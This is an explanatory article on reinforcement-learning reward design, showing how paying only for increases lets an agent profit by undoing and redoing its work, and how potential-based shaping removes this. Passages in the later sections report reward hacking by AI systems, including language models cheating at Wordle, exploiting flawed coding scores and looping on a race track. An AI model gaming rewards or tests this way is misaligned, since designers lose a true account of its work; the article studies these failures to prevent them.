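# How rewards for improvement invite gaming: why paying only for increases can make an agent undo its own work

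## Rewards for changes and rewards for states

In reinforcement learning, a designer trains a computer program, the agent, by giving it a numerical reward for what it does. The reward can depend on the state of the world, such as how clean a room is, or on changes in that state, such as how much cleaner the room has just become. If the designer rewards improvements but does not penalize deterioration, the agent can earn more by spoiling good work and redoing it than by leaving it alone.

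Russell and Norvig (1995) give an early example in *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They consider an agent whose job is to vacuum a dirty floor, and suggest that a plausible measure of its performance is the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. In a footnote, they warn that under this measure some clever agent is bound to bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and get a good score. They add that one really wants to measure how clean the floor is, but weighing the dirt is easier.

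A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* puts the warning in the main text and describes a simpler trick. An agent rewarded for collecting dirt can clean the floor, dump the dirt back out, and clean again, so it needs no fresh dirt. The chapter suggests rewarding the agent for having a clean floor instead, for example with one point for each clean square at each time step, perhaps with a penalty for electricity and noise. Dumping dirt would then not increase the agent's reward. The chapter's general rule is to base the measure on what one actually wants in the environment rather than on how one thinks the agent should behave.

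### Basic terms

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out most of the field's vocabulary. An agent acts on an environment one step at a time. At each step, the environment is in some state, the agent chooses an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. For the vacuum cleaner, the state is the machine's position and which squares are dirty, and a simple policy is to suck if the current square is dirty and otherwise move to the next one. An episode, such as a single shift, is one run from a starting state to an end point.

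The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as it can over the whole episode, and not merely at the next step. Its return is the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, in Murphy's example, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86, and after 17 steps 0.84, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. With γ = 0 it would care only about the next reward. With γ = 1, which is a safe choice when the episode has a fixed length, it would count early and late rewards alike.

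The agent learns by trial and error. It tries actions, some of them at random, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to a high return more likely. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compares the reward to the score in a game, which grades the play without specifying the moves. A designer who can rate solutions therefore doesn't need to know how to produce one, and the agent may end up better at the task than anyone who could have taught it. However, Roy explains that the designer writes the reward with certain situations in mind, and an agent exploring a large environment will eventually reach others. The learning algorithm has access only to the rewards, not to what the designer intended.

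Introductory accounts often write the reward as a function of the current state and the action. Murphy also allows it to depend on the next state, which a reward for change requires because it compares the state before the action with the state after it.

### Three ways to turn a score into a reward

Suppose the designer can give each state a score, written Φ, that measures how good the state is. The score might be the share of squares that are clean, or the negative of the distance left to a destination. In current robotics it is often an estimate of progress through a task. *ProgressCompass* (2026) analyses a score of this kind, which is the number of steps the robot has completed plus the finished fraction of its current step, all divided by the total number of steps. A robot halfway through the third of four steps has a score of 2.5/4, or 62.5 on a scale from 0 to 100.

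A score is not yet a reward. Let Φ(now) be the score before an action and Φ(next) the score after it. Then the designer can choose among these rules:

- Increase-only reward: max(0, Φ(next) − Φ(now)). The agent receives the rise in the score if there is one, and zero otherwise.
- Symmetric difference reward: Φ(next) − Φ(now). The agent receives the rise, and pays for a fall at the same rate.
- State-based reward: Φ(next). The agent receives the score itself, whatever it was before.

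The increase-only and symmetric difference rules are both delta-based: they compute the reward from a change. Some sample steps show how the payments compare.

| What happens to the score | Increase-only | Symmetric difference | State-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 40 to 60 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Stays at 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Falls from 60 to 45 | 0 | −15 | 45 |

The delta-based columns differ only in the bottom row. Because of that difference, an agent that drops from 60 to 45 and climbs back gets a reward of 15 under the increase-only rule, but a net reward of zero under the symmetric rule, ignoring discounting. The state-based rule keeps rewarding an agent for sitting still in a good state, as a vacuum cleaner should in a clean room.

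A designer can adopt the increase-only rule without writing an explicit max into the reward function. Let Φ be minus the weight in grams of the dirt on the floor, so that Φ is zero for a spotless floor and negative for any other. Each gram the cleaner sucks up raises Φ by one and earns one unit of reward, while each gram it dumps lowers Φ by one without reducing the reward. A reward for "dirt collected" is therefore the sum of all the increases in Φ, with the decreases left out. Any scheme that counts good events and ignores their reversal has the same form.

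Whether this happens depends on small details of the scoring. In *The Vacuum World*, a program from a university course, an agent cleans dirt from a grid. The scoring is described as 100 points for each piece of dirt vacuumed up, less one point per step and less 1,000 if the agent fails to return home. This description resembles the measure the textbook warns about, but the code counts the pieces of dirt inside the agent at the time. An agent that dumped a piece and picked it up again would lose 100 points and then regain them, and it would also lose a point for each extra step. Dirt from outside the grid would still earn points, if the agent had a way to fetch it, because the program counts the dirt in the agent and not the dirt left on the floor.

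### Why designers pay for changes

One reason to reward changes instead of the clean floor itself is that changes can be easier to measure, as Russell and Norvig note in their footnote. A scale under the dust bag can weigh the dirt collected, while judging the cleanliness of a whole floor takes sensors all over it or a lot of inspection.

A more general reason is that success is often rare. Roy describes an agent that has to find its way to a destination and receives a reward only on arrival. Until it stumbles on the place, it has no feedback to learn from. A small reward for each move that brings it closer can speed up learning dramatically, though Roy adds that a naive version may teach the agent to run in circles. Sparse feedback is also a problem when developers train language models to reason. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts an outcome reward, which depends only on the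 final answer, with a process reward, which grades each step of the reasoning. The outcome reward is simple, but it is sparse and gives little indication of which part of a long solution deserved it. In robotics, *RoboStep* (2026) computes reward terms from the latest observation and the one before it, so the robot gets feedback continually. It also gives the robot a one-time bonus for completing each step of the task.

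A state-based reward can also arrive at every step, so frequent feedback alone is not an argument for rewarding differences. The argument for differences is that they help show which action deserves the reward. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) make this argument most clearly in *Rewarding Progress*, for language models that solve mathematics problems in written steps. One can estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from any point in a partial solution by having a model finish the solution many times and counting how often it succeeds. That chance is a score of the state. Setlur and colleagues propose to reward each step with the chance after it minus the chance before.

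Their example is a search that keeps two partial solutions and tries three possible next steps in all. One step lowers the chance of success by 0.05. Another, which starts from the less promising partial solution, raises it by 0.20. If the search ranks the results by their chance of success, it keeps the harmful step and discards the partial solution from which the helpful one started. The harmful step ranks higher because it started from the more promising partial solution. The score of the resulting state reflects both how promising the earlier state was and how much the step helped or hurt, so subtracting the earlier state's score isolates the effect of the step.

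Rewarding changes instead of states also removes the reward for a lucky start. Under a state-based reward, a cleaner that begins its shift in a nearly spotless room gets almost the full reward for doing nothing, while one that starts in a filthy room gets little even as it works hard. Setlur and colleagues describe a similar problem in language models. Suppose a step merely restates the question, and the model that finishes the solution is strong enough to succeed anyway. The chance of success after the step is high, so a reward based on that chance alone would be high too, even though the step didn't help. A reward based on the change in that chance would be zero, because restating the question leaves it the same.

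Experiments support this, but the estimates of success have to come from a different model. If the model in training supplies them, rewarding the changes produces exactly the same updates as rewarding the final answer alone. Setlur and colleagues therefore use a second model, the prover, to finish the solutions. The prover must not be too strong, because if it can succeed from anywhere, its chance of success barely changes from step to step. A prover weaker than the model in training can still help. They combined the change-based reward with the reward for a correct final answer. Compared with the final-answer reward alone, accuracy rose by more than 6 per cent and reinforcement learning needed roughly a fifth to a sixth as much data. The combination also did better than using the chance of success itself as the step reward, which is the relevant comparison between rewarding changes and rewarding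 states.

Rewarding progress is an older idea than language models. In *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems*, Mataric (1996) worked with four wheeled robots that learned to forage for pucks and two six-legged robots that learned to push a long box towards a light. She proposed "progress estimators", functions that reward or punish a robot according to its immediate measurable progress towards a goal. She proposed them because they make learning on noisy hardware less sensitive to occasional errors, encourage exploration and reduce thrashing. They also make a robot less likely to earn a reward for inappropriate behaviour that reached the goal by chance.

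Both proposals allow negative rewards. Mataric's estimators include punishments, and the language model loses reward when a step lowers the chance of a right answer. The argument for rewarding changes seems strong to me, but it is an argument for measuring differences and doesn't require the designer to ignore decreases.

### Specification gaming

The dirt-dumping cleaner is an example of specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected around 60 examples by then. They blame the specification rather than the learning algorithm, which works as intended if the agent collects a lot of reward. A better algorithm can make the problem worse, since a weak one might never find the loophole. One cause they list is badly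 designed reward for intermediate progress. Rewarding intermediate progress can change which policy is best unless the reward takes a particular form, called potential-based shaping.

In many of these cases the designer measured the wrong thing. In one, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm raised that face by flipping the block over instead of stacking it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar risk in grading steps of reasoning. If the grader favours steps that look plausible over steps that are valid, the model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. The fix in both cases is to score where the block is or whether the step follows.

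Suppose the score Φ measures the cleanliness of the floor without error, and cleanliness is all the owner cares about. The increase-only rule still gives the vacuum cleaner an incentive to dump dirt and clean it up again, because the fault lies in how the rule converts the score into reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a stand-in reward unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected return from the true reward. Take the cleanliness of the floor at each step as the true reward and the sum of its increases as the stand-in. An agent that switches from cleaning once to dumping and re-cleaning all day raises its return from the stand-in, but the floor is dirty for more of the day, so the stand-in is hackable. A more accurate dirt sensor would not help, because the rule would still count every drop in cleanliness as zero.

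## How paying only for increases makes going backwards profitable

An agent rewarded only for increases in its score earns reward on any route that leaves a state and returns to it, as long as the score changes along the way. The proof takes a few lines of arithmetic.

### Why every cycle pays

A cycle is a sequence of actions that ends in the state where it began. If a cycle takes L steps and the score changes by d₁, d₂, …, d_L at each step, these changes add up to the last score minus the first, because every score in between is added once and subtracted once. This cancelling is called telescoping. The first and last states are the same, so the changes add up to zero.

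The rises must therefore equal the falls. If the rises total P, the falls total P as well, and the whole movement up and down is 2P. An increase-only reward pays for the rises alone, which gives

pay per cycle = P = ½(|d₁| + |d₂| + … + |d_L|).

The agent's total reward for returning to its starting score is positive unless the score never changes. If the score goes from 60 to 45, up to 55, down to 50 and back to 60, it moves 15 + 10 + 5 + 10 = 40 points and the agent earns half of that, 20. That is 5 more than it earns for falling to 45 and climbing straight back.

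Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, prove this for a bonus that pays an agent for getting closer to a goal, and work out what happens when the agent repeats the cycle. Without discounting, n cycles pay nP, and only the end of the episode limits the total. With a discount factor γ below 1, each repetition starts L steps after the previous one and is worth γ^L times as much, so the total can't exceed

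P + γ^L·P + γ^(2L)·P + … = P/(1 − γ^L).

The true figure is a little lower, because the formula treats all the reward in a cycle as if it arrived at the first step.

In their example, an agent paces between two neighbouring cells of a small grid. A step towards the goal raises the score by at most 0.118, and the round trip takes six actions because the agent has to turn around twice. With γ = 0.99, the discounted total from pacing forever is at most 0.118/(1 − 0.99⁶), or about 2.0. The reward for reaching the goal is slightly less than 1, plus any bonuses the agent picks up on the way, so pacing can be as rewarding as finishing the task. None of the 20 agents they trained with this bonus learned the task.

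### The cleaning robot in numbers

A room holds 10 units of dirt. At each of 100 steps, a robot can remove one unit, tip a full bag of 10 units back onto the floor, or do nothing. It earns one point for each unit it removes. If it cleans the room once and then stops, it earns 10 points in the first 10 steps and nothing in the other 90.

A robot that cleans, dumps and cleans again earns 10 points per cycle of 11 steps, ten to clean and one to dump. Nine cycles take 99 steps and earn 90 points, and the robot picks up one more unit in the last step, for a total of 91. No other schedule earns more, because with eight dumps only 90 units are ever on the floor, and a tenth dump would leave only 90 steps for cleaning.

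After eight dumps and nine cleanings, the robot has 90 points and a spotless floor, with two steps left. If it uses those steps to dump the bag again and pick up one unit, it gains a ninety-first point but leaves the owner with nine units of dirt on the floor when the shift ends. The floor is spotless at the end of 91 of the 100 steps if the robot cleans once, but at the end of only nine if it keeps dumping. A reward for the clean floor itself would therefore rank cleaning once above repeated dumping.

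The robot gains from dumping only if the shift lasts at least 12 steps, because a shorter shift leaves no time to clean up afterwards. In 12 steps it can clean, dump and pick up one unit, which earns 11 points instead of 10.

### When leaving a good state pays

The robot is a special case, since dumping costs it nothing and it values late points as much as early ones. More generally, suppose the reward pays a for each unit gained and charges b for each unit lost. The agent gives up one unit now and recovers it k steps later. Let c be the cost of the effort this takes, valued at the moment of the loss. Compared with staying put, the agent's return changes by γ^k·a − b − c. Leaving the good state therefore pays when

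γ^k·a > b + c.

An increase-only reward sets b to zero. The comparison assumes an agent earns nothing by staying put. If it could earn rewards from other work, c should include the rewards it gives up.

Discounting on its own never removes the incentive. With b and c both zero, the left side is positive for every γ above zero, because even an impatient agent gets some reward for restoring the good state and none for staying there. Discounting matters once effort or a charge counts against that reward. Suppose the effort offsets half the undiscounted reward for a unit. With γ = 0.99, the agent profits from any loss it can repair within 68 steps, while with γ = 0.9 it must repair the loss within six.

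Suppose the cleaning robot uses some electricity each time it cleans or dumps, and none when it stands still. The table gives each policy's return when electricity is free and the shift never ends, followed by the electricity cost at which dumping stops being worthwhile.

| Discount factor | Clean once | Clean and dump forever | Dumping stops paying at a cost per action of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9.56 | 91.4 | 0.90 points |
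| 0.9 | 6.51 | 9.49 | 0.85 points |
| 0.5 | 1.998 | 1.999 | 0.50 points |

The last column shows that electricity costs are hard to use to stop the robot from repeating the cleaning. At one point per action, even the first cleaning is no longer worthwhile. With γ = 0.99, the designer would have to set the cost between 0.90 and 1 to get a robot that cleans the room and then leaves it alone. The range is narrow because cleaning takes about the same effort the second time as the first, so a cost high enough to discourage the repetition nearly discourages the first cleaning too. A low discount factor widens the range, but the ten points for the first cleaning are then worth only two to the robot.

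Discounting has more effect when the cycle competes with a large reward for finishing. Reward shaping is the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learner. Klassen's (2016) slides on the subject, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, show four positions in a row with a goal beyond them. Each move along the row gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed the agent up, the designer adds 3 for every move toward the goal except the last. Each of those moves now gives 2, while a move back still gives −1, so each round trip gains 1. Klassen notes that without discounting, repeating this cycle becomes better than going to the goal.

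With discounting, a small change in γ can reverse which policy is best. At γ = 0.99, endless round trips are worth about 51, while going straight to the goal from the far end is worth about 103. At γ = 0.999, the round trips are worth about 501 and going straight to the goal about 106, so the agent does better if it never arrives.

A penalty for losses works more directly. In the earlier 100-step shift, with no discounting and free electricity, a robot that loses half a point for each unit it dumps does best by dumping eight times, which leaves it with 90 − 40 = 50 points. If the penalty is 0.9 points, the same plan earns 18, still more than the 10 for cleaning once. Dumping remains profitable until the penalty reaches a full point per unit.

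### Four conditions and some hard cases

Adding up rewards around a cycle also explains a general result about shaping. In *Shaping*, Parr (2024) gives the intuition that, without discounting, the added rewards should sum to zero around every cycle. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, had traced several well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards that lack the potential-based form, which generalises this requirement to discounted tasks. Parr explains that an added reward without that form changes the best policy in some environment, though this may not be the environment in which the designer uses it. For example, an increase-only reward does no harm if a vacuum cleaner has a sealed bag and no way to make a mess.

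For a profitable cycle, four conditions have to hold:

1. The agent can cause the loss, or let it happen.
2. The agent can reverse it, at least in part.
3. Enough time remains for the recovery.
4. The charge and the effort together come to less than the discounted pay for recovering.

Suppose a dog tracks mud across the floor, and the robot earns points for cleaning it up. Nothing has gone wrong so far. The designer may have decided not to subtract points when cleanliness falls because it seems unfair to penalize the robot for what the dog does. But the robot now gets a higher return when the dog is muddier. If it can open the garden door, or can close it and doesn't, it can gain points from the mud without tipping out its own bag. Sealing the bag therefore prevents only one of the ways the floor can get dirty again.

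Neglect is harder to judge, because the answer depends on how things decay. Suppose ten units of dust settle during the first 90 steps of a shift. The robot earns ten points whether it removes each unit as it lands or leaves them all until the last ten steps. If each trip from its dock costs 0.3 points, ten trips leave it with 7 points and a single trip at the end leaves it with 9.7, so it does better to let the dust lie. (Discounting pulls the other way, since it favours early pay.)

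*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test environments, includes a garden in which every watered tomato has a 3 per cent chance of drying out at each step. The agent's reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered, but suppose it were rewarded for each act of watering instead. A dry tomato can't dry out again, so the agent would earn most by watering it at once. With weeds, the agent can earn more by waiting, because they spread. If a weed patch grows by 5 per cent a step and γ is 0.99, each step of waiting raises the discounted reward for clearing it by about 4 per cent.

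An agent can't earn an increase-only reward by undoing irreversible damage, but the reward doesn't discourage such damage either. In another of the environments, an agent must push a box aside to reach a goal. The short path pushes the box where the agent can't retrieve it, while a longer path leaves it retrievable. The agent loses a point for every step, so it earns more by taking the short path. An increase-only reward for the box's position would give the agent no reason to trap the box for its own sake, but the agent would still take the short path because trapping the box would carry no penalty.

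Partly reversible damage can be worse than damage that is fully reversible or fully permanent. Suppose that each time the cleaning robot empties its bag, one unit of dirt sinks into the carpet for good. The robot collects ten units, then nine, and so on down to one. It earns 55 points in 64 steps, compared with 10 points for cleaning once, and leaves nine of the original ten units stuck in the carpet. The robot keeps gaining from emptying its bag until almost no dirt is left to recover.

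An uncertain ending weakens the incentive much as discounting does. If each step carries a 10 per cent chance that someone switches the robot off, a point expected k steps from now is worth 0.9^k of a point today, exactly as if γ were 0.9. If dumping is free, the incentive remains, for the reason given above.

A penalty for losses also has to apply wherever the agent can incur them. *OVRL-V2* (2023) describes a navigation agent that had to reach a place and stop there facing the right way. Inside a circle around the goal, the agent gained reward for turning towards the goal and lost the same amount for turning away. Outside the circle, turning did not affect its reward. The agent could enter the circle facing away from the goal, gain reward by turning towards it, leave, turn around without penalty and come back in. The trained agent did this repeatedly at the end of its route.

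### The best policy and the policy that training finds

The inequality identifies the policy with the higher return, but training may not find that policy, because a learning algorithm can reinforce a cycle only after the agent has tried one. As Krakovna and colleagues pointed out, a weak algorithm may never discover a loophole. The cleaning robot can discover its loophole easily, because it can earn a point on the next step after a random dump, even though the dump itself earns nothing. If the recovery took a hundred steps of skilled work, the robot could dump its bag many times in training without learning that dumping can increase its total reward.

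Evidence from other kinds of reward hacking suggests that finding a hack takes time and depends partly on luck. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), language models played ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row, with a memory of earlier games and a way to cheat by finding the hidden solution. Three models often needed several games to discover the cheat, and after using it once they almost always used it again. Two other models never cheated. The models learned only from memory and did not themselves change, but the three that cheated showed a similar delay followed by a rapid switch.

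Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs in which language models learned to solve coding problems and could exploit a flaw in the scoring. They noted when each model began using the exploit in at least half of its attempts. A model that exploited the flaw more often at the start did not necessarily reach that point sooner. The timing also depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem, and it varied between repeated runs with identical settings. Even so, they could use a handful of smaller runs to predict the typical timing under new settings with an error of about 11 per cent, and they roughly doubled the time models took to reach the halfway point by reordering the problems.

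Training can also settle on a cycle that earns no more than the intended behaviour. Leike and colleagues' boat race has a circular track with arrow tiles. The agent gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile clockwise and loses 1 point per step, for 100 steps without discounting. Moving back off the tile loses only the usual 1 point, so the reward counts progress but not its reversal. An agent that steps on and off one tile enters it 50 times and earns 150 − 100 = 50 points. Leike and colleagues note that doing laps earns the same, so the reward favours neither policy.

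Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained language models of four sizes on a text version of this race. Models of every size ended up stepping back and forth. The two largest earned about 22 points, while a separate measure of progress around the track, which the models never saw, ended near zero. Çağatan and Zhao blame a failure of exploration, because the models could read the grid well enough to go straight for the nearest reward and so never tried a lap. That explains how they got stuck, but I doubt that trying a lap would have helped much, since a much larger model that completed laps without any training on the task averaged only 24 points on the same reward.

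Removing the incentive doesn't guarantee the behaviour will disappear either. A designer can train an agent to consider only the next few steps, so that a recovery beyond those steps can't motivate a loss now. *MONA* (2025), which proposes such a method, warns that a short-sighted agent may still set up a longer exploit by accident if the set-up happens to earn reward in the short term. Suppose the cleaning robot spills its bag whenever it takes a shortcut over a doorstep, and the shortcut saves electricity. A robot that looks one step ahead will take the shortcut to save electricity, then find dirt on the floor and earn points for cleaning it up.

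A reward that leaves the best policy unchanged can still alter what an agent learns. Khabibullaev and Dandekar stress that the guarantee for potential-based shaping applies to the return over a whole episode, whereas their learning algorithm adjusts the policy using the rewards of individual steps and their sums over short stretches. Some of their agents also got stuck in loops under a potential-based bonus, although looping was not the best policy there.

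## Charging for losses as well as paying for gains

The most direct repair is to charge for losses too, with the symmetric difference reward. Write Φ₀ for the score at the start of an episode, Φ₁ for the score after one step, and so on up to Φ_T at the end. Without discounting, the rewards add up to

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ_T − Φ_(T−1)) = Φ_T − Φ₀.

The intermediate scores cancel when the rewards are added up, so the agent's return is its final score minus its starting score, whatever route it took. Going from 60 to 45, up to 55, down to 50 and back to 60 earned 20 points under the increase-only reward. The same route earns −15 + 10 − 5 + 10 = 0 when the reward also subtracts losses.

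The cleaning robot with a 100-step shift can therefore earn at most 10 points, and it earns them on any schedule that leaves the floor spotless at the end. It earns 10 whether it cleans once and stops, dumps eight times and cleans nine times, or idles for 90 steps and then cleans once. The charge for losses removes the profit from dumping, but it gives the robot no reason to keep the floor clean before the shift ends. Deducting a small amount for electricity would make dumping less rewarding than cleaning once, though the robot would still have no reason to clean early rather than late.

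With a discount factor below 1, the terms no longer cancel. If the score rises by 20 now and falls by 20 ten steps later, the penalty is discounted more than the reward, and at γ = 0.9 the agent keeps about 13 points.

### The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell

Ng, Harada and Russell restored the cancellation by multiplying the later score by the discount factor. Their subject was shaping, so the difference comes on top of a reward R for the task itself, and they wanted to rule out failures like that of a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles. Their added reward is

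F = γΦ(next) − Φ(now).

Over T steps its discounted total is

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + … + γ^(T−1)(γΦ_T − Φ_(T−1)) = γ^T·Φ_T − Φ₀.

Φ is called a potential when it is used this way. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) works out the analogy with physics behind the name. The energy needed to carry a weight up a hill depends on the heights of the two ends, not on the path. Likewise, the total of F depends only on the first state, the last state and, because of discounting, the number of steps.

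The theorem is about two decision problems that differ only in their reward, which is R in one and R + F in the other. If F has the form above, the two problems have the same optimal policies. The basic version assumes that γ is below 1, the potential is bounded and the task never ends. For γ = 1, Klassen adds the condition that every policy eventually reaches a final state where rewards stop.

The proof that this form is safe uses Q-values. Q*(s, a) is the best return open to an agent that is in state s and begins with action a. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

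Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state, E is the average over the states that might come next, and the maximum runs over the next action a′. In words, the best return is the immediate reward plus the discounted best return from the next state onwards. Klassen derives the theorem from this equation as follows.

1. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. The left side becomes Q*(s, a) − Φ(s).
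2. On the right, add γΦ(s′) and subtract it again. Since Φ(s′) is the same for every a′, the subtracted copy can move inside the maximum: Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max(Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].
3. Write Q̂(s, a) for Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). The line above then reads Q̂(s, a) = E[R + F + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)].
4. This is the Bellman equation of the problem that pays R + F. The equation has only one bounded solution when γ is below 1, so Q̂ must be the table of best returns in that problem.
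5. Adding F has therefore lowered the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s). Whichever action was best before is still best.

The same subtraction applies to any fixed policy, so the added reward preserves the whole ranking of policies. A policy within 5 points of optimal in the shaped problem is also within 5 points of optimal in the original.

In the row of four positions in Klassen's slides, without discounting, an agent that received 3 extra points for each step forward gained 1 point on every round trip. Suppose instead that the positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9. A step forward between positions still gives −1 + 3 = 2, but a step back now gives −1 − 3 = −4. A round trip therefore loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added the extra points.

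### A return that no policy can change

The formula implies that a cycle of L steps that starts and ends at a score of Φ earns γ^L·Φ − Φ, or (γ^L − 1)Φ. Standing still for L steps earns (γ − 1)Φ at each of them, and the discounted sum is

(γ − 1)Φ · (1 + γ + … + γ^(L−1)) = (γ^L − 1)Φ.

The table checks this for two steps with γ = 0.9.

| Two steps from a score of 60 | First reward | Second reward, discounted | Total |
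|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 60 | −6 | −5.4 | −11.4 |
| Fall to 45 and return | −19.5 | 8.1 | −11.4 |
| Rise to 80 and return | 12 | −23.4 | −11.4 |

An agent that stands still after being rewarded for a high score loses a little of that reward at each step, like interest on a loan. This loss offsets the advantage of gaining reward early and giving it back later.

Under the theorem, an agent can't raise its return by looping. This is often summarized as a cycle earning no shaping reward, but Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the summary is too strong, since single steps around a cycle can earn large rewards. Even the total can be positive if scores are negative. For example, a floor with ten units of dirt has a score of −10, so at γ = 0.9 the robot receives −9 + 10 = 1 point for each step in which it leaves the dirt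 alone.

It can't raise its return from F in any other way either. As T grows, γ^T·Φ_T approaches zero, leaving −Φ₀. Jenner and colleagues state this for every infinite path from a given start. For example, suppose the cleaning robot's shift never ends. If it cleans the floor at once, it receives 1.9 points, then 1.8, and so on down to 1.0 for the last unit of dirt, and nothing afterwards, for a discounted total of 10. If it never moves, it receives 1 point a step forever, and the discounted total is also 10. The total is the same if it cleans and dumps forever.

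A designer who makes the theorem's formula the robot's only reward has therefore given the robot nothing to optimise. Shaping cannot serve as an objective for the same reason that it leaves the best policy unchanged, so the designer needs another reward to express what they want.

Shaping can still guide learning, because a learner does not know the returns in advance. The robot receives 1.9 points for cleaning or 1 for idling on its first step, long before it could discover that the totals are equal. Klassen describes the ideal case, in which the potential of each state equals the best return available from it. The expected shaped reward is then exactly zero for the best action and negative for every other action, so an agent that looks only one step ahead already behaves optimally. Nobody knows that potential before solving the task, but an estimate may be good enough. For a grid where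 each move succeeds 80 per cent of the time and loses the agent a point, Ng, Harada and Russell estimated the potential as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed precisely what kind of help this is. He considered Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects one entry after each step. The correction is a fraction of the error

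r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where r is the reward it has just received. Suppose one learner starts with a table Q₀ and receives the shaping reward. A second learner receives no shaping, but its table starts at Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). On the first step, the second learner's error contains an extra γΦ(s′) from the next state's entry and an extra −Φ(s) from the current one. Those extras are exactly the shaping reward that the first learner receives, so both learners make the same correction. Their tables still differ by Φ(s) afterwards, and the argument repeats for every later step.

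Within any state, the two tables differ by the same amount for every action, so a learner that picks actions by comparing their values will behave identically with either table. Wiewiora notes that almost all the usual selection rules work this way. For such a learner, a fixed potential is a set of initial estimates, which experience gradually overwrites. If the estimates start too low, the learner may take time exponential in the size of the problem to find the goal even once, while in a deterministic environment overly high estimates keep that time polynomial.

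*On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (Dai, 2022) measures the difficulty of a learning problem by the highest expected cost of getting from one state to another, and proves that shaping can change this measure by at most a factor of two. Shaping is also exactly equivalent to changing the agent's initial value estimates only when those values are stored in a table. In deep networks, adding a constant to every potential can change how well shaping works, although in theory it should make no difference.

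### Leaving out the discount correction

Parr mentions that designers sometimes skip the discount and use the plain difference Φ(next) − Φ(now) even though γ is below 1. To find the return, collect the terms for each score. Φ₁ enters with a weight of 1 when the agent arrives and a weight of −γ when it takes the next step, which leaves 1 − γ. Φ₂ enters with γ and −γ², which leaves γ(1 − γ), and so on. The discounted sum is therefore

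−Φ₀ + (1 − γ)(Φ₁ + γΦ₂ + γ²Φ₃ + …).

The bracket is the return from a state-based reward. The plain difference multiplies that return by 1 − γ and subtracts the starting score. Neither changes the ranking of policies, provided that the agent cannot influence where it starts. The weights add up to 1, so the agent maximises a weighted average of the scores that follow, with earlier ones counting more.

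The table compares the three rewards for the cleaning robot in an endless shift with γ = 0.9 and free electricity.

| Reward | Clean once | Clean and dump forever | Leave the dirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase-only | 6.51 | 9.49 | 0 |
| Plain difference | 6.51 | 4.41 | 0 |
| Potential-based difference | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Only the plain difference ranks cleaning once above both alternatives. When the robot has no other reward, leaving out the correction gives it a sensible objective. The robot also prefers cleaning now to cleaning later, which it did not under the undiscounted difference.

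When the change in score is added to a task reward, leaving out the discount factor γ can make the agent choose the wrong behavior. Suppose an agent can settle permanently in one of two rooms. The first has a score of 0 and gives 1 point of task reward per step, while the second gives no task reward but has a score of 200. With γ = 0.99, staying in the first room is worth 100 points. Entering the second gives a single reward of 200, which the agent never loses because it never leaves, so it chooses the room where it does no useful work. At γ = 0.999, the first room is worth 1,000 points and the agent chooses correctly. If the change in score included γ, the agent would lose 2 points per step in the second room at γ = 0.99, and over time these losses would cancel the reward for entering.

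An error in the correction can also discourage the agent from raising its score. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, specify that the γ in the shaping reward must be the one the agent uses in learning. If the designer uses a different value, g, each later score has a weight proportional to g − γ in the agent's discounted total. With g = 0.95 and γ = 0.99, that weight is negative, so the agent gains by keeping its score low.

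### Why no other added reward is safe everywhere

In the other half of the theorem, Ng, Harada and Russell found that changing rewards in a way that lacks the potential-based form may lead to worse policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". The one exception is multiplying every reward by a positive constant. MDP stands for Markov decision process, the formal name for the kind of decision problem described so far.

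The proof relies on two routes that have the same start, end and length but earn different totals from the added reward. We can then design an environment where the agent must choose between them and the task reward favours the route with less added reward, but by less than this difference. The agent will then take the wrong route. For example, suppose the added reward counts only increases and γ = 0.9. One route stays at 60 for two steps and earns no added reward, while the other drops to 45 and returns to 60, which earns 0.9 × 15 = 13.5. Even if staying at 60 earns 5 points more in task reward, the agent will choose the drop.

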